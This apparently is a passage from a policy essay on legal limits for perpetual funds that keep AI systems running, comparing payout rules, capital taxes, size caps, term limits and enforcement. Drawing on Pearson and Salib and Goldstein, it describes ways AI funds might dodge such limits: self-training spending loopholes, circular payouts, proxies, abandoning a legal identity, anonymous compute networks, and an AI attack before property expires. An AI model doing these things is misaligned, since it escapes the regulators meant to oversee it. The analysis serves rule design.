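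A ban on accumulation works well only if the fund's growth counts as income. Shares in a company that pays no dividend can rise in value for decades without producing any income for the trustee to pay out. Profits kept inside an LLC also fall outside the ban. For the ban to work, there must also be someone to receive the income, and a purpose trust may have no such person.

A compulsory payout avoids the argument over what counts as income, because it depends on the fund's total value. American law already makes private foundations, which are charities that usually live off an endowment, spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If the founder's fund grew by 5% and paid out 5%, it would stay at $10 million while the economy grew by 2%. Each year its share of the economy would be multiplied by:

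(1 + 0.05 − 0.05) / (1 + 0.02) = 0.98

The share would shrink by about 2% a year and halve in 35 years. Unlike a fixed term, the payout would reduce the share from the first year.

But the fund's share stays level only if the payout equals the fund's return minus the economy's growth rate. That is 3% in this example, but 28% for a fund that earns 30%. With a 5% payout, the second fund would still double its share every three and a half years. Trammell says the foundation rule will be "close to meaningless" in a fully automated economy unless legislators raise the percentage. A better rule would base each fund's payout on its own return, so that no large fund could keep outgrowing the economy.

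The law would also have to decide whether the AI system's upkeep counts toward the payout. If it does, a $10 million fund with a 5% annual payout and a $300,000 annual hosting bill owes people only another $200,000 a year. If it doesn't, the fund pays out its whole 5% return and has to cover hosting from principal, so it runs out of money in about 33 years.

Counting every kind of upkeep as spending would leave a large loophole. Trammell notes that people under a spending rule might "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. An AI system could likewise meet the rule by spending its whole payout on training a more capable version of itself, so only the cost of running the existing system should count.

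Who receives the money matters even more. If one AI fund pays 5% to a second, which pays 5% to a third, each obeys the rule, but no money leaves the group and its total holdings still grow by the full 5% a year. A payout rule therefore has to name acceptable recipients, such as living people, the public treasury or charities that no AI system controls.

If the treasury receives the payouts, a payout rule is much the same as a tax on capital. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how heavy such a tax should be in a model where an AI entity owns all the capital and people live on the tax revenue. They compare the tax to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow for later. In their simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. It rises to about 11% in an example where growth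 is faster and people care more about spreading their consumption evenly over time.

Neither rate would stop the AI entity from growing. In the faster example, its capital grows by 20% a year before tax, about 15% after the 4% tax and 7% after the 11% tax. Korinek and Lockwood want to use AI wealth to provide for people, and a fast-growing source of revenue suits that aim. A government worried about the power that comes with the wealth would have to tax more heavily than their model recommends.

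Canada already has a tax that partly serves the same purpose as a perpetuities rule. Every 21 years, it taxes most personal trusts as if they had sold all their assets at market value. *Charities and the rule against perpetuities* argues that this would discourage perpetual trusts even if Canada repealed the rule. But the tax slows growth only modestly. If it took a quarter of the gain, a fund earning 5% a year would still grow by about 4.1% a year.

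A cap on size is the most direct limit, and Crawford wants one for purpose trusts. Cheong suggests an even narrower arrangement for AI companions, in which a person or institution pays the system's limited expenses and the system accumulates nothing. Cheong thinks this may be the most that current law can reasonably offer, but also asks whether many such systems could together hold enough to move markets, which a cap on each fund would not address. Pearson points out that one agent could operate through many vehicles, so officials would have to add up everything held for systems that share a model, an operator or a goal.

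A low cap could also leave injured people without compensation. Pearson considers making AI agents hold more money, because a fine cannot deter an agent with nothing to lose. A cap conflicts with that aim if a system that may hold only $10 million can do $50 million of damage. Compulsory insurance could reconcile the two, since the insurer would hold the money for victims and the system's own fund could stay small. Pearson warns that premiums would have to reflect each agent's record, and that an agent might abandon its legal identity to escape a bad record.

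A human residual claimant can limit a fund only indirectly, by having a reason to take money out. The claimant might prefer to let the fund grow, as many shareholders do, but the wealth would at least belong to someone who will die, may have to pay estate tax and can be outvoted. The claimant would need a right to demand the money, like the beneficiaries in *Saunders v Vautier*, because a right to whatever remains when an AI system shuts down may never be worth anything if the system can run indefinitely. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a hypothetical version for crypto agents, in which heirs or a common pool take over an agent whose owner has died, lost the keys or abandoned it.

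A payout tied to the fund's return seems the best of these limits. It applies every year, it doesn't require deciding when an AI system dies, and a fund can comply without closing. Officials would still need to know what each fund holds and who is behind it, and they cannot learn this about an anonymous wallet.

### A term limit could end a mind

Ending a fund might also end the AI system that depends on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems should own their weights and the computing power they need to exist, and that this property should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. If these systems had interests that mattered morally, a law that took everything after 21 years would be hard to defend, even if the fund had grown alarmingly large.

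This is a good objection to a rule that takes the whole fund, but it is weaker against a limit on the surplus. The law could leave the roughly $6 million needed for permanent hosting, or at least the $20,000 for storage, and take the rest. *Against Coercion* would probably not accept money held by a trustee as a substitute for ownership. It also leaves open which systems would qualify and how to count copies. Without a rule for counting copies, a system could multiply its protected reserve by copying itself.

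Inalienable computing power would raise the judges' original worry again, because nobody could ever sell it. Chips wear out, so the right would have to cover a permanent income to replace them.

A fixed term also weakens the argument that property gives AI systems a reason to keep the peace. In Salib and Goldstein's model, peace is the better choice only while at least about 1,667 trades lie ahead, or about four and a half years at one trade a day. If the AIs knew they would lose all their property on a fixed date, attacking would look better to them once less than that was left. People who expected this would have a reason to strike before then, which would give the AIs a reason to strike even earlier. Salib and Goldstein do not consider a term limit, but judging by their numbers, a yearly payout would probably be safer because it has no final date.

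### Human dynasties would escape the same rule

A limit on AI systems alone would leave the richest families free to accumulate. Trammell argues that after full automation nearly everything could end up with the people who start richest, save most, take the right amount of risk and bind their heirs to do the same. Families have mostly failed to do this because somebody eventually spends the money. A perpetual trust with an AI manager could prevent that, and the limit would not cover it because its beneficiaries would all be human.

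*dos capital*, an online reply to Trammell, objects that this picture assumes AI systems will not hold much property themselves. If they are allowed to own capital, the reply argues, they will end up controlling all of it. That is an overstatement, because governments can tax or seize property, and the reply itself expresses doubt that they would respect ownership without limit. But an AI fund fits Trammell's description of a likely winner unusually well, because it can be perfectly patient and has no children to spend the money. Most such funds, however, lack a large starting sum.

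Enforcement is another reason not to single out AI systems. Pearson expects any law that treats agents and humans differently to be hard to enforce, since an agent can pay a person to open an account for it. The founder could name a cousin as the beneficiary of a dynasty trust and have the cousin promise to spend the money on the system. A payout rule for every very large private fund, whoever benefits, would make that arrangement pointless. But it would be much harder to pass, because it would annoy the families and trust companies that persuaded states to drop the old limits.

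### Founders would choose other jurisdictions

States abolished the rule against perpetuities to attract trust business, and some would presumably compete for AI funds too. Pearson notes that companies need teams of lawyers to find the most favourable place to register, while a capable AI system could do it easily.

High returns let capital move between countries faster. Trammell imagines an investor with equal amounts in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country then takes around a decade to hold twice as much as the high-tax one at a 5% return, but only one year at a 100% return. Trammell adds that future technology might let capital operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's reach.

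Courts in a few states might refuse to recognise perpetual trusts created elsewhere, as Horowitz and Sitkoff think those states' constitutions require. Such a refusal would not affect a foreign company, which does not depend on trust law.

Financial pressure has a better record. Trammell cites a 2010 American law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States if they failed to report American account holders. Switzerland then gave up its long tradition of bank secrecy. A country with large markets could make a similar threat against banks and cloud companies that deal with AI funds above the limit.

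Some funds would still escape the limit. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes networks that sell computing power to anyone, even a program, without requiring an account or a company. AI agents with their own wallets already pay for their computing this way. A fund that ran one modest system could probably avoid enforcement by using such a network. But to get a noticeable share of the world's chips, a fund would have to deal with the few companies that make and host most of them. The law is easier to enforce against those companies because they have known addresses, licences and a lot to lose.
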